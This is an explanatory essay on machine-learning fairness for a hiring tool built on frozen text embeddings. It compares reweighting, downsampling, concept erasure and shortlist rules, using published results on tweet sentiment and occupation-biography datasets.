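In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) ran the test of reweighting that is closest to the hiring company's case. They froze two pretrained text encoders and trained only a small head on each. Each head had two layers of 300 units, making it more flexible than the hiring tool's linear head.

The first task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with the label taken from an emoji originally in the tweet. The tweets were grouped by whether they resembled African American English or Standard American English. Of the 100,000 training tweets, 40 percent were happy and resembled African American English, 40 percent were sad and resembled Standard American English, and the other two combinations made up 10 percent each. The test set had equal numbers of all four combinations. The encoder was DeepMoji.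 *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) reports that it was trained on 1.246 billion tweets containing common emojis. It had therefore already learned something very close to the task.

The second task was to predict people's occupations from their biographies, with gender as the group and about 257,000 biographies for training. Here the encoder was BERT, which had not been trained on occupations, and the test set had the same uneven mix as the training set.

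Reweighting gave each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its cell. The table compares it with these methods:

- Downsampling here makes the groups equally common within each label.
- Nullspace projection removes directions that reveal the group from the learned representation.
- Adversarial training adds classifiers that try to guess the group, and trains the head's layers to defeat them.
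- FairBatch changes how often training draws from each cell, depending on the current gaps.
- The equal-opportunity loss is Shen and colleagues' own method, in the version that compares the two groups within each label.

| Method | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: gap | Biographies: micro F1 | Biographies: macro F1 | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 16.7 |
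| Reweighting | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 8.6 |
| Downsampling | 76.2 | 15.0 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| Nullspace projection | 72.8 | 36.8 | 79.5 | 71.4 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial training | 74.5 | 30.6 | 79.7 | 70.9 | 16.8 |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 10.8 |
| Equal-opportunity loss | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 12.8 |

The gap is the root mean square of the true positive rate gaps over all labels, in percentage points. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of people given a label who belong to it. Micro F1 and the F1 score for tweets both equal accuracy here. Macro F1 averages the scores of the 28 occupations, so a rare occupation such as rapper counts as much as a common one such as professor.

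On the tweets, reweighting removed almost two thirds of the gap and raised accuracy by 4 points. On the biographies, it roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 6 points. FairBatch cut the gap on the biographies to 10.8 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The equal-opportunity loss is itself a form of reweighting that changes during training. It adds to the ordinary loss

λ Σ_y Σ_a |L(y, a) − L(y)|

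where L(y, a) is the average loss in a cell, L(y) is the average loss for the whole label and λ sets the strength. With two groups, this raises the weight of whichever group currently has the higher loss for each label and lowers the other's by the same amount. The lower weight can even become negative, which the fixed weights discussed so far cannot.

### Why accuracy rose on tweets and fell on biographies

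A head trained on the original tweets learns to associate African American English with "happy", but this association doesn't help on a test set where all four combinations of dialect and sentiment are equally common. Reweighting makes the training data match that test set. In the biographies, gender and occupation are linked in the same way in the training and test sets, so the training data already matches the test set without reweighting.

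The unweighted head would probably be more accurate than the reweighted one on a test set of tweets with the original skew. Suppose the unweighted head's gap is equally large for happy and sad tweets and follows the skew in the data. It then classifies about 92 percent of the tweets that fit the pattern correctly and 52 percent of those that don't. That gives 84 percent accuracy on tweets in the training proportions, while the reweighted head would score 81 percent at best. The gain in accuracy on tweets thus comes from the choice of test set, as in the earlier Gaussian example of a spurious feature.

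Reweighting also changes the biography data more than the tweet data. For the tweets, weighting by inverse cell size is the same as joint balancing, and the weights are only 0.625 and 2.5. For the biographies, weighting by inverse cell size also makes all 28 occupations equally common. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, list 42,130 male professors and 88 female rappers in the training data, so each female rapper gets 479 times the weight of a male professor. Under joint balancing, the ratio would be about 5, and no cell's weight would exceed 7.6.

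Professors outnumber rappers 84 to 1, but the weighted head is trained as though the two were equally common. On a test set with the natural mix, it will predict rare occupations too often. For example, 100,000 biographies would include about 350 rappers. A head that correctly labelled 90 percent of them and mislabelled only 0.5 percent of everyone else as rappers would produce about 320 correct "rapper" labels and 500 wrong ones. Such errors would explain why macro F1 fell, even though it counts every occupation equally.

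Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from equalising the occupations, which the company doesn't need to do. In another experiment that supports this, Shen and colleagues added weight only for the gender with the higher loss in each occupation, and the gap fell to 9.0 points with 80.0 percent accuracy. Full reweighting achieved nearly the same gap with 76.2 percent accuracy. The researchers' own explanation is that the weights depend only on how common a cell is, not on how hard its occupation is to recognise.

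The results in *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) complicate this explanation. Han and colleagues also used frozen BERT, but averaged its vectors over all the words instead of using Shen and colleagues' single summary vector. That change alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points and improved the gap by 2.4. They then compared several balancing targets.

| Target and method | Training biographies | Accuracy | Gap |
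|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Genders equal overall, weighted | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Genders equal within each occupation, weighted | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Genders equal within each occupation, downsampled | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All cells equal, weighted | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| All cells equal, downsampled | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Balancing the genders overall changed almost nothing, because women are already 46 percent of the data. Weights that balance gender within each occupation reduced accuracy, which suggests that equalising the occupations was not the only problem. Downsampling to the same target did better on both accuracy and the gap, with a seventh of the data. With plentiful data, the two methods should give similar results. The classifier head may have memorised the rare combinations of gender and occupation, which makes weighting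 less effective but doesn't affect downsampling in the same way. The tuning may also have contributed, because the researchers chose the settings with the smallest gap among those that met a minimum accuracy.

Six of the 56 cells have fewer than 384 training biographies, half the number of BERT's dimensions. In the earlier two-class theory, no weight could equalise the error rates when the rare cell was smaller than this. The theory assumed a linear head and squared loss, so it is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that the company should be wary of any weight meant to correct errors on a cell of only 88 biographies.

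### What may explain the remaining gap

Some of the remaining 8.6-point gap on the biographies is chance. Even if a head's true recall were 75% in every cell, the test set would show a root-mean-square gap of about 3.6 points. Most of this comes from small cells, such as the roughly 34 female rappers in the test set. Removing the chance component would lower the 8.6-point gap only to about 7.8, because the squares of the chance and true gaps add.

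Two different patterns of error could produce the reweighted head's results on the tweets. In the first, the head correctly labels 84 percent of happy tweets and 69 percent of sad ones in African American English, with the figures reversed for Standard American English. It is equally accurate for both dialects but tends to label African American English as happy and Standard American English as sad. In the second, it correctly labels 84 percent of both happy and sad tweets in Standard American English but only 69 percent of both in African American English, which would suggest a weaker label signal in that dialect. Both patterns have an accuracy of 76.2 percent, and both have a gap of 14.7 points because squaring the gaps removes their direction. Using different cut-offs for the two dialects could fix the first pattern but not the second.

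Experiments that went past balance point towards the first pattern. Han, Baldwin and Cohn weighted the tweets so that 40 percent of happy tweets were in African American English, instead of the balanced 50 percent. The gap fell from 21.5 to 11.3 points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 74.0 to 74.5 percent. (Their gap with balanced weights was larger than Shen and colleagues' 14.7 points, though both used DeepMoji.) Going past balance would narrow the gap if the balanced head still leans towards "happy" for African American English, but would widen it if the only problem were a weaker signal with errors spread evenly over happy and sad tweets.

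Weights fade during training, but that can't fully explthe gaps between groups. Han, Shen and colleagues sampled training tweets so that dialect and sentiment were unrelated, which made weights unnecessary, and gaps of roughly 10 to 18 points remained for every method. They also found that an unweighted head was fairer when trained on a 40 percent mix than on a balanced one. The frozen encoder may associate dialect with sentiment, or the features it uses for sentiment may shift with dialect.

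Another possibility is that the embeddings encode the label differently for each group. Han, Baldwin and Cohn built a classifier head with a shared part and a separate part for each group, and trained it with balancing weights. On the tweets, this cut the gap from 21.5 to 13.8 points. A larger ordinary head had a gap of 20.9 points, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement. But this head also receives the dialect as an input, so it may have learned only a different cut-off for each dialect. On the biographies, it lowered the gap only from 7.4 to 7.1 points. That gives little support for a group-specific signal there, although 88 female rappers are probably too few to train a separate part well.

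The experiments do not show how much of the gap any frozen-encoder method could remove. Shen and colleagues never fine-tuned the encoders, and suggest that doing so might remove more of the bias. An average over 28 occupations does not show whether the classifier found more female surgeons or fewer male ones. The company would need results for each combination of occupation and gender, along with the earlier check of training a head on women alone.

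### How the measure changes the verdict

The choice of score can decide whether reweighting looks worthwhile, even for the same predictions. Han, Baldwin and Cohn combined accuracy and the gap into a distance from an ideal classifier, where lower is better. On the biographies, the reweighted head scored 0.092 and the uncorrected head 0.093, nearly the same, even though reweighting had more than halved the gap. Someone who cares mainly about missed candidates would judge reweighting differently.

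The mix of people in the test set also matters. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the biographies and tested it on three versions of the test set. One had the original mix, and the other two had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, one by repeating biographies and the other by removing them.

| Measure | Original mix | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by removing |
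|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap: correlation with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision gap: correlation with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

Separation measures departures from equalised odds. Sufficiency measures how much true occupations depend on gender among people with the same prediction. Higher values of either mean more bias. Changing how the test data is prepared can make the same model look about ten times fairer or nearly five times less fair by these measures.

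The reversal for precision follows from base rates, as the unweighted head in the earlier spurious-feature example shows. On the company's original mix, 98 percent of the men the head labels surgeons are surgeons, compared with 87 percent of the women. On a balanced mix, the figures are 82 percent for men and 98 percent for women. The head and its true positive rates are the same in both cases, but the balanced mix has many more male nurses for it to mislabel.

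Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets for measuring a model's bias. That makes sense for comparing models, but a recruiter needs to know the precision among the people who will be on the list, so the company should measure precision on its own mix of candidates. True positive rates are safer to compare across test sets, because changing the size of a cell does not change the share of it that the head finds.

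They also warn against measuring bias only inside the embedding. Across models trained on the biographies, how easily gender could be extracted from the embedding was clearly related to the gap in sufficiency when both measures used the same biographies (r² = 0.567). The relationship disappeared when the embedding measure came from a different dataset (r² = 0.025).

### Newer models on the same data

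Work on the biographies in 2026 has mostly used other measures or other kinds of classifier. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audits newer embedding models by the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same occupation, and treats higher similarity as less bias. On its own, this measure is a poor guide for the hiring company, because an embedding that gave everyone the same vector would get a perfect score even though no classifier head could use it to distinguish surgeons from anyone else.

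Language models can also classify biographies directly from a prompt, without a separate head. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 was 72.4 percent accurate on a reduced version of the dataset, with a root-mean-square gap of 28.5 points. Both figures are worse than those for the uncorrected BERT head in 2022, but that head was trained on 257,000 labelled examples, and a smaller test set inflates the gap. With four existing debiasing methods, the gap ranged from 25.9 to 30.4 points. Llama-3.1 was more accurate overall for women (76.4 percent) than for men (69.2 percent), but these overall figures reveal little about individual occupations.

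*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 small open language models on 30,000 biographies. The average model was 17.8 points less accurate than the best one, and its gap between predictions for men and women was 10.4 points wider than the smallest. This gap is a form of demographic parity. Because men and women in the data differ in how often they hold each occupation, a perfectly accurate classifier would have a gap of about 23 points, while one that labelled everyone a professor would have none. The model with the smallest gap could therefore be one that recognises occupations badly.

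Researchers still test new repairs on the biographies and the tweets. *KINDER* (2026), for example, tries a new form of concept erasure on both. But the language-model comparisons and the similarity audit don't test a reweighted head on a newer frozen embedding. Shen and colleagues' results with BERT are still the closest evidence, so a company with a newer encoder would need to repeat the experiment on its own embeddings.

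## Equal rates and unequal allocation

The error rates reported so far come from judging each biography on its own. The head predicts "surgeon" whenever the score is above zero, no matter how many other people it has already labelled surgeons. A recruiter with time to read only 200 biographies will instead read the 200 with the highest scores. The cut-off then depends on the number of places, and each person who gets a place keeps someone else out.

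### A shortlist from a classifier that passes

In the earlier Gaussian example of a weaker label signal, a single coordinate z averages ±1.5 for men and ±0.5 for women, with the sign depending on occupation. Suppose the company has 1,000 men and 1,000 women to screen, and half of each group are surgeons. With the cut-off at zero, the head labels exactly half of each group as surgeons, so it satisfies demographic parity.

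Now the recruiter asks for the top 10 percent. A head with the same slope for everyone ranks people by z, and the cut-off rises to about 1.965. The selection rates are

men: ½[1 − Φ(0.465)] + ½[1 − Φ(3.465)] ≈ 16.1 percent

women: ½[1 − Φ(1.465)] + ½[1 − Φ(2.465)] ≈ 3.9 percent

Women get 39 of the 200 places, about a fifth. The shortlist includes 32 percent of the male surgeons and 7 percent of the female surgeons.

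Men and women have the same average score, but men's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.80 against 1.12. A high cut-off therefore favours men. If the recruiter instead rejected only the bottom 10 percent, 161 of the 200 people rejected would be men.

A more accurate head makes the shortlist worse for women. The true log-odds of being a surgeon are 3z for men and z for women, so a head that learns them scores a typical female surgeon much lower than a typical male surgeon. The top 200 people all have at least a 99.5 percent chance of being surgeons, and about one female surgeon in a million would score that high, so the shortlist would be entirely male.

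Sample weights barely help, and no single weight suits both the ordinary cut-off and the shortlist. Joint balancing changes nothing because the cells are already equal in size. Giving female surgeons a weight of 2.72 closes the true positive rate gap at the ordinary cut-off, as calculated earlier, but the shortlist still has no women on it. Making half the shortlist women would take a weight of about 270, and the resulting head would label practically every woman a surgeon at the ordinary cut-off.

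The company could also impose a rule on the shortlist itself. The table compares several rules for filling the 200 places. Under every rule, the company chooses the highest scorers within each gender.

| Rule | Men / women | Surgeons on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off on z | 161 / 39 | 196 |
| Same cut-off on the probability of being a surgeon | 200 / 0 | 200 |
| Women's selection rate at least four fifths of men's | 111 / 89 | 189 |
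| Equal selection rates | 100 / 100 | 187 |
| Equal true positive rates | 93 / 107 | 185 |

The second rule finds the most surgeons. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) uses the same property in its proofs: when capacity is fixed, applying one probability cut-off to everyone finds the most true positives. But excluding every woman gains only about four surgeons compared with the first rule. Equal selection rates lose about nine, which many employers might think reasonable.

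Limiting the gap in percentage points can do little to prevent unequal allocation when places are scarce. Suppose the recruiter has only 20 places and gives them all to male surgeons. The true positive rate is 4 percent for men and zero for women, which satisfies a rule that allows a 10-point gap. The ratio of the two rates, or the number of women on the list, would reveal the disparity. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) proves a similar result for applicants considered one after another. It shows that, under certain conditions, the most accurate rule that keeps the gap within a set tolerance rejects everyone from one group.

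### When the wider spread is noise

Men's scores are more spread out in this example because the embedding contains more information about their occupations. A group's scores can also be more spread out because they are noisier. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) considers two groups whose true quality has the same distribution, but whose quality the decision-maker estimates with different amounts of random noise. Whenever fewer than half of the candidates can be selected, picking the highest estimates favours the group with the noisier estimates.

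Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 among both men and women. The recruiter sees men's quality exactly, but noise raises the standard deviation of the estimates for women to 2. If the recruiter selects the top 200 estimates from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 171 women and 29 men are selected, many of the women because noise raised their estimates. The average true quality of those selected is 0.96. If the recruiter takes the top 100 of each gender instead, the average rises to 1.32.

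Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always raise the average quality in this setting, and that the four-fifths rule never lowers it. When a shortlist leads to interviews that reveal true quality, equal rates help if the shortlist is very long or only slightly longer than the number of jobs, but they can do some harm at lengths in between.

So a wider spread of scores can mean that a group is easier to assess or that it is harder to assess. Equal selection rates make the company select fewer surgeons in the first case and improve its choices in the second. The company can tell which case applies by checking how many of the highest-scoring men and women are surgeons.

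### Bias measures and actual places

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether common bias measures predict who gets a limited number of places. They note that an earlier survey of language research found only four papers that both cited allocation harms as a motivation and proposed a way to measure or reduce them. All four, including the original biographies study, classified occupations without allocating anything.

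The researchers had ten language models score candidates on two tasks. In the first, the models scored résumés for four real job listings, each résumé bearing a name that suggested one of eight combinations of gender and race. In the second, they graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers then repeatedly drew pools of candidates, picked the top few by score and calculated the gaps between groups in selection rates and true positive rates.

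The table shows how closely three measures correlated with those gaps. The average score gap is the difference between two groups' mean scores. Earth mover's distance measures how far one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. The rank-biserial correlation pairs every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's candidate does.

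| Measure | Résumés: selection gap | Résumés: true positive gap | Essays: selection gap | Essays: true positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average score gap was nearly useless and often ranked more biased models as fairer. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the résumé scores were heavily skewed, with extreme outliers, while the essay scores were closer to a bell curve.

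They recommend the rank-biserial correlation, but it would not detect the disparity in the Gaussian shortlist. A randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman exactly half the time, so the measure is zero even though men get four fifths of the places. The average score gap is also zero, although both distributions are Gaussian. Measures that summarise the whole range of scores can miss differences at the top. Simulating the shortlist itself is safer and takes little extra work once the company has the scores.

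### Résumés ranked by embeddings

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and added names associated with Black or White men or women to the résumés. They used three embedding models to turn the texts into vectors. For each job description, they shortlisted the 10 percent of résumés whose vectors were most similar to its own.

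Each name group had the same résumés, so an unbiased system would select the groups equally often. There were 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names did significantly better than Black names in 85.1 percent of them. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9 percent and worse in 11.1 percent. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27.

The result for race depended on how the researchers chose the names. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, in line with the US population. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was. This would still disadvantage applicants with rare names, but it makes it harder to say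 what a repair should target.

Sample weights could not have helped with this system, because it ranks résumés directly by their similarity to the job description and has no head to train. The tests record whether a difference was statistically significant, not how many places a group lost. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the data and notes that the original results are averages for each model or occupation. Such averages can hide individual jobs for which the shortlist leaves out nearly everyone from one group.

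Newer audits mostly ask language models to judge résumés directly, and their results are mixed. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models picked women more often than equally qualified men. For software engineering jobs, they favoured White candidates over equally qualified Black ones when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick someone.

Some audits measure how often a model outputs yes. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares these rates by race over 24,024 pairs of résumés per model. These rates don't show who would be chosen if interviews were limited. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It scores 41 versions of each résumé, 40 of them with subtle social or cultural markers, and counts how often each group's version ties for the highest score.

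*Beyond the Name* (2026) applied all three kinds of measure to résumés without names. Most models advanced every candidate, which guarantees parity but does not narrow the recruiter's choice. Average scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by a common effect of less than 0.13 points out of 100. The top-score measure was too noisy to be conclusive, and the order of the groups changed from model to model. The study therefore found no detectable harm from screening but could not rule out small effects among the top-scoring candidates, where they would matter most.

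### Parity at a minority's expense

Reweighting can also improve a parity measure by making a classifier find fewer people who need help. The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show how much of an apparent improvement can arise this way. The simulations used accurately labeled tabular data with three numerical features and a group indicator, not embeddings. For each combination of group size and prevalence, the researchers generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people, trained classifiers with and without joint-balancing weights, and tested them on held-out data.

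When the group with more true cases made up a fifth of the population, reweighting cut the gap in false negative rates (the share of true cases missed) from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. It also roughly halved the gap in positive predictions. But about three quarters of the reduction in the false negative gap came from the 6.1-point rise in the minority's false negative rate described earlier.

| Size of the group with more cases | Rise in its false negative rate | Share of the improvement due to that rise |
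|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 6.1 points | 74% |
| Half | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 42% |
| Four fifths | 2.0 points | 15% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes because the increase in errors in the minority nearly equals the decrease in the majority. In a population of 50,000 with a minority of 10,000, the minority has 82 more missed cases and the majority has about 85 fewer.

The pattern held for all six kinds of classifier, with the minority's false negative rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates were almost equal before reweighting, but reweighting made the minority's rate 4.3 points higher than the majority's.

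When the minority had fewer cases than the majority, the same weights did much more good. The minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0. So the method doesn't always harm minorities, and the company can predict the direction of the effect from the base rates before training. The exact figures won't carry over to a frozen embedding, because an embedding of a biography contains many traces of gender. In these simulations, the classifier could tell the groups apart only through the indicator, since the other features were unrelated to group.

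### Levelling down

Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness researchers often do this without noticing. Equal opportunity requires only that groups have equal true positive rates, so rates of 60 percent satisfy it as well as rates of 90 percent. Researchers usually choose the most accurate classifier that satisfies this rule. Satisfying it with the least loss of accuracy often means changing the least certain decisions in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

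The paper's main example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients finds more of their cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by deliberately missing more cancers among White patients, but this doesn't help any Black patients. The paper compares this to Jackson, Mississippi, closing its public swimming pools in response to a desegregation order.

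The minority group in Ionescu and colleagues' study suffered a loss of this kind, even though the majority gained. Because the weights shift each group's log-odds separately, a hospital could raise the majority's predicted risk without changing the minority's. But if it had too few follow-up appointments for everyone flagged, flagging more majority patients could leave fewer appointments for the minority.

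In computer vision, levelling down can go further and hurt both groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) tested a range of existing fairness methods on CelebA, including oversampling, adversarial training and fairness penalties. They improved the usual gap measures but lowered accuracy for both men and women. The paper's explanation, which resembles the earlier one for weights on separable data, is that a network that fits its training data perfectly has no unfairness left there to correct, so differences on new images come mainly from how well it generalises to each group. Making the network worse for everyone can then shrink the gap.

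Their own method generates extra synthetic images for whichever group currently has the lowest accuracy. In one test with 10,000 training images, it raised accuracy for the worse-off gender from 85.7 to 85.9 percent, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who chose models by that gap would have rejected the method. When they applied it to the four combinations of gender and label, using 160,000 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent and the gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, though overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

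There is a good case for accepting some losses. Places on a shortlist are scarce, so including more women means including fewer men, and a rule against making anyone worse off would preserve the existing allocation whatever had caused it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such losses for scarce goods such as jobs and university places, particularly when one group has an entrenched advantage. They give the example of a college that may be unable to fund women's sports teams at the level men's teams have come to expect. They also allow that a temporary loss might sometimes be justified to pressure a company to fix its model.

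A lower true positive rate may also overstate the loss. In the earlier example of a spurious feature, balancing makes the head miss more male surgeons but mislabel far fewer male nurses as surgeons. Male surgeons lose an advantage they had only because of their gender, and recruiters waste less time on mislabeled nurses.

Whether a loss is justified therefore depends mainly on whether someone else can benefit only if it happens. This is usually true of a fixed-length shortlist, where adding one person means leaving out another. It is usually not true of a diagnosis, though a shortage of scanners or specialists can create the same trade-off. The same weights on the same classifier could be reasonable in a hospital with such a shortage and indefensible in one without it.

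### When the labels are biased

All of this assumes the labels are right. Suppose the company trains its head on recruiters' past judgements of suitability, and the recruiters wrongly recorded 40 percent of suitable women as unsuitable. If half of the men and half of the women were suitable, the records show 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women as suitable. That difference would be a reason to worry about joint balancing if the data were accurate, but here the recruiters' errors caused it, so the weights shift the head's predictions in the right direction.

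Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study this situation in theory. They assume that both groups have the same true share of positives, and consider two kinds of bias against one group: some of its positive examples are missing from the data, or some are recorded as negative. Their reweighting method raises the weight of that group's recorded positives until its share of positives matches the other group's.

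If the missing examples are a random sample of the group's positives, this repairs the data completely, given unlimited data. Mislabelled examples are harder to repair because they remain in the data as false evidence against similar people. The table shows the results of applying both kinds of weights to the recruiters' records, assuming that the errors are random among suitable women and that the head receives gender and is flexible enough to learn the resulting probabilities. The first column shows the minimum true probability of being suitable at which the head accepts a person.

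| Weights | True chance needed, men / women | Highest possible score for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 83% | 60% |
| Joint balancing | 60% / 65% | 70% |
| Women's positives raised to match men's share | 50% / 50% | 78% |

Joint balancing removes most of the unfairness at the cut-off, and Blum and Stangl's weights remove all of it. But even with their weights, among candidates who are certain to be suitable, women score only 78 percent and men score 100. A recruiter who shortlisted the highest scores would still pass over the best women. Weights can thus correct biased labels for yes-or-no decisions while leaving much of the bias in a ranking.

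Reweighting can also leave under-recording uncorrected. Suppose a minority's true rate of postpartum depression is 13.5 percent, against 10 percent for everyone else, but doctors screen its members less often and record a rate of only 10 percent. The recorded rates are equal, so joint balancing gives everyone a weight of 1 and doesn't correct for the missing cases. If the minority's recorded rate were 7 percent, the weights would raise its predicted risk, but only towards the overall recorded rate of just under 10 percent. Ionescu and colleagues also use postpartum depression to make the general point that reweighting may partly correct a disparity if a group's cases are under-recorded but cause harm if the recorded difference is real.

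The errors may not be random either. If recruiters always rejected women who had taken career breaks, the data contain no positive examples of such women to upweight. The extra weight goes to women without career breaks, and the head may associate breaks with unsuitability even more strongly. Women's overall selection rate could rise without any gain for the group the recruiters treated worst.

When suitable women are under-recorded at random, those recorded correctly are a fair sample of all suitable women, so the company can still estimate women's true positive rate from the biased records. This is why Blum and Stangl can prove that requiring equal true positive rates on the biased data recovers the best classifier under a wide range of conditions. They also assume that the groups have equal true base rates and that the best classifier's errors are spread evenly, which a company could rarely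 confirm.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) develops weights for individual examples that make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones. This guarantee depends on a model of how a biased but otherwise accurate labeller would have changed the labels. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) also proposes weights for data with a known bias, and reports that the performance of many fairness methods varies widely once researchers add label bias or remove examples. Before using such weights, the company has to find out how its records became biased. It could ask several assessors to judge again a random sample of past applications, including many that the first recruiters rejected, without showing them the original decisions.

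### What to measure

The company should first measure selection rates at the quota it will use. It can draw many pools of candidates from held-out data, fill each shortlist by score and record how many men and women get places. If the number of places varies, it should repeat this for several quotas, because the gap between men's and women's rates can grow, shrink or reverse as the cut-off moves. Results from small shortlists vary considerably by chance. With 100 places and an expected 20 women, the number of women will often be about four above or below that.

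Evaluations should report errors for each group in absolute numbers, before and after reweighting. In the Gaussian example, the shortlist based on z leaves out 339 of the 500 male surgeons and 464 of the 500 female surgeons. Most of those omissions are unavoidable with 1,000 surgeons and 200 places, so it is more useful to compare the lists that different weights produce. For a medical tool, the equivalent is the number of additional missed cases per 10,000 members of each group. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) also counts false alarms as a separate concern, since each one takes a bed, an interview or part of a budget that someone else could have had.

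The company should also check calibration for each gender near the cut-off. On the shortlist based on z, a man who barely makes the list has a 99.7 percent chance of being a surgeon, while a woman with the same score has an 88 percent chance. Women at the cut-off therefore don't face a higher standard, and the shortlist is short of women because the embedding has weaker information about them. If women near the cut-off were surgeons more often than men with the same score, the ranking would undervalue them, and correcting the scores would give them more places.

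A calibration check is only as reliable as the labels it uses. Without weights, the head trained on the recruiters' records gives a score of 60 percent to women who are certain to be suitable, and the recruiters recorded 60 percent of those women as suitable. The head looks perfectly calibrated on those records, so the company needs the reassessed applications for this check as well.

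## Repairs that change the embedding, the head or the threshold

Reweighting training samples changes only the head and leaves the embeddings unchanged. Among other repairs, concept erasure edits the embeddings, fine-tuning changes the encoder that produces them, constraints change the head, and group-specific thresholds change the head's decisions.

### Erasing gender from the embedding

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. Applied to the hiring tool, it would work like this:

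1. Train a linear classifier with coefficients w to predict gender from the embedding z.
2. Replace each z with z − (w·z)w/|w|². The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the changed embeddings and project again. Stop when no linear classifier beats guessing the more common gender.
4. Fit the occupation head to the projected embeddings.

With two genders, each round removes one dimension. In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this weakness by using a neural network's gradients to find the directions to remove.

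*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did, and changed the rest of the embedding space less.

Belrose and colleagues' method, from *LEACE* (2023), also needs only one projection. It relies on the fact that no linear predictor of gender can beat a constant guess if men's and women's embeddings have the same average. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, set out the steps. The method first rescales the embedding so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the direction in which the average man and the average woman differ, removes it, and undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the result is

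r(z) = z − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ is the average embedding, Σ is its covariance matrix and c is the covariance of each coordinate with gender. Among linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the embeddings least. The company needs gender labels to calculate c but not to process new biographies.

### How erasure removes the label signal

In the earlier example of a spurious feature, one coordinate averages +1.5 for surgeons and −1.5 for nurses, and 90 percent of men are surgeons and 90 percent of women are nurses. The average man therefore scores +1.2 and the average woman −1.2, although the coordinate carries no information about gender beyond occupation. LEACE would remove the whole coordinate, leaving the head with nothing to distinguish surgeons from nurses.

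When a second coordinate averages +1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, LEACE leaves some usable information in the embedding, but the results are odd. The table uses heads fitted by least squares, and each coordinate has variance 1 within every cell.

| | Surgeons found, men / women | Nurses mislabelled, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.6 / 77.8 | 22.2 / 2.4 |
| LEACE on all biographies | 59.3 / 98.2 | 1.8 / 40.7 |
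| LEACE within each occupation | 93.3 / 93.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| Joint balancing | 93.3 / 93.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |

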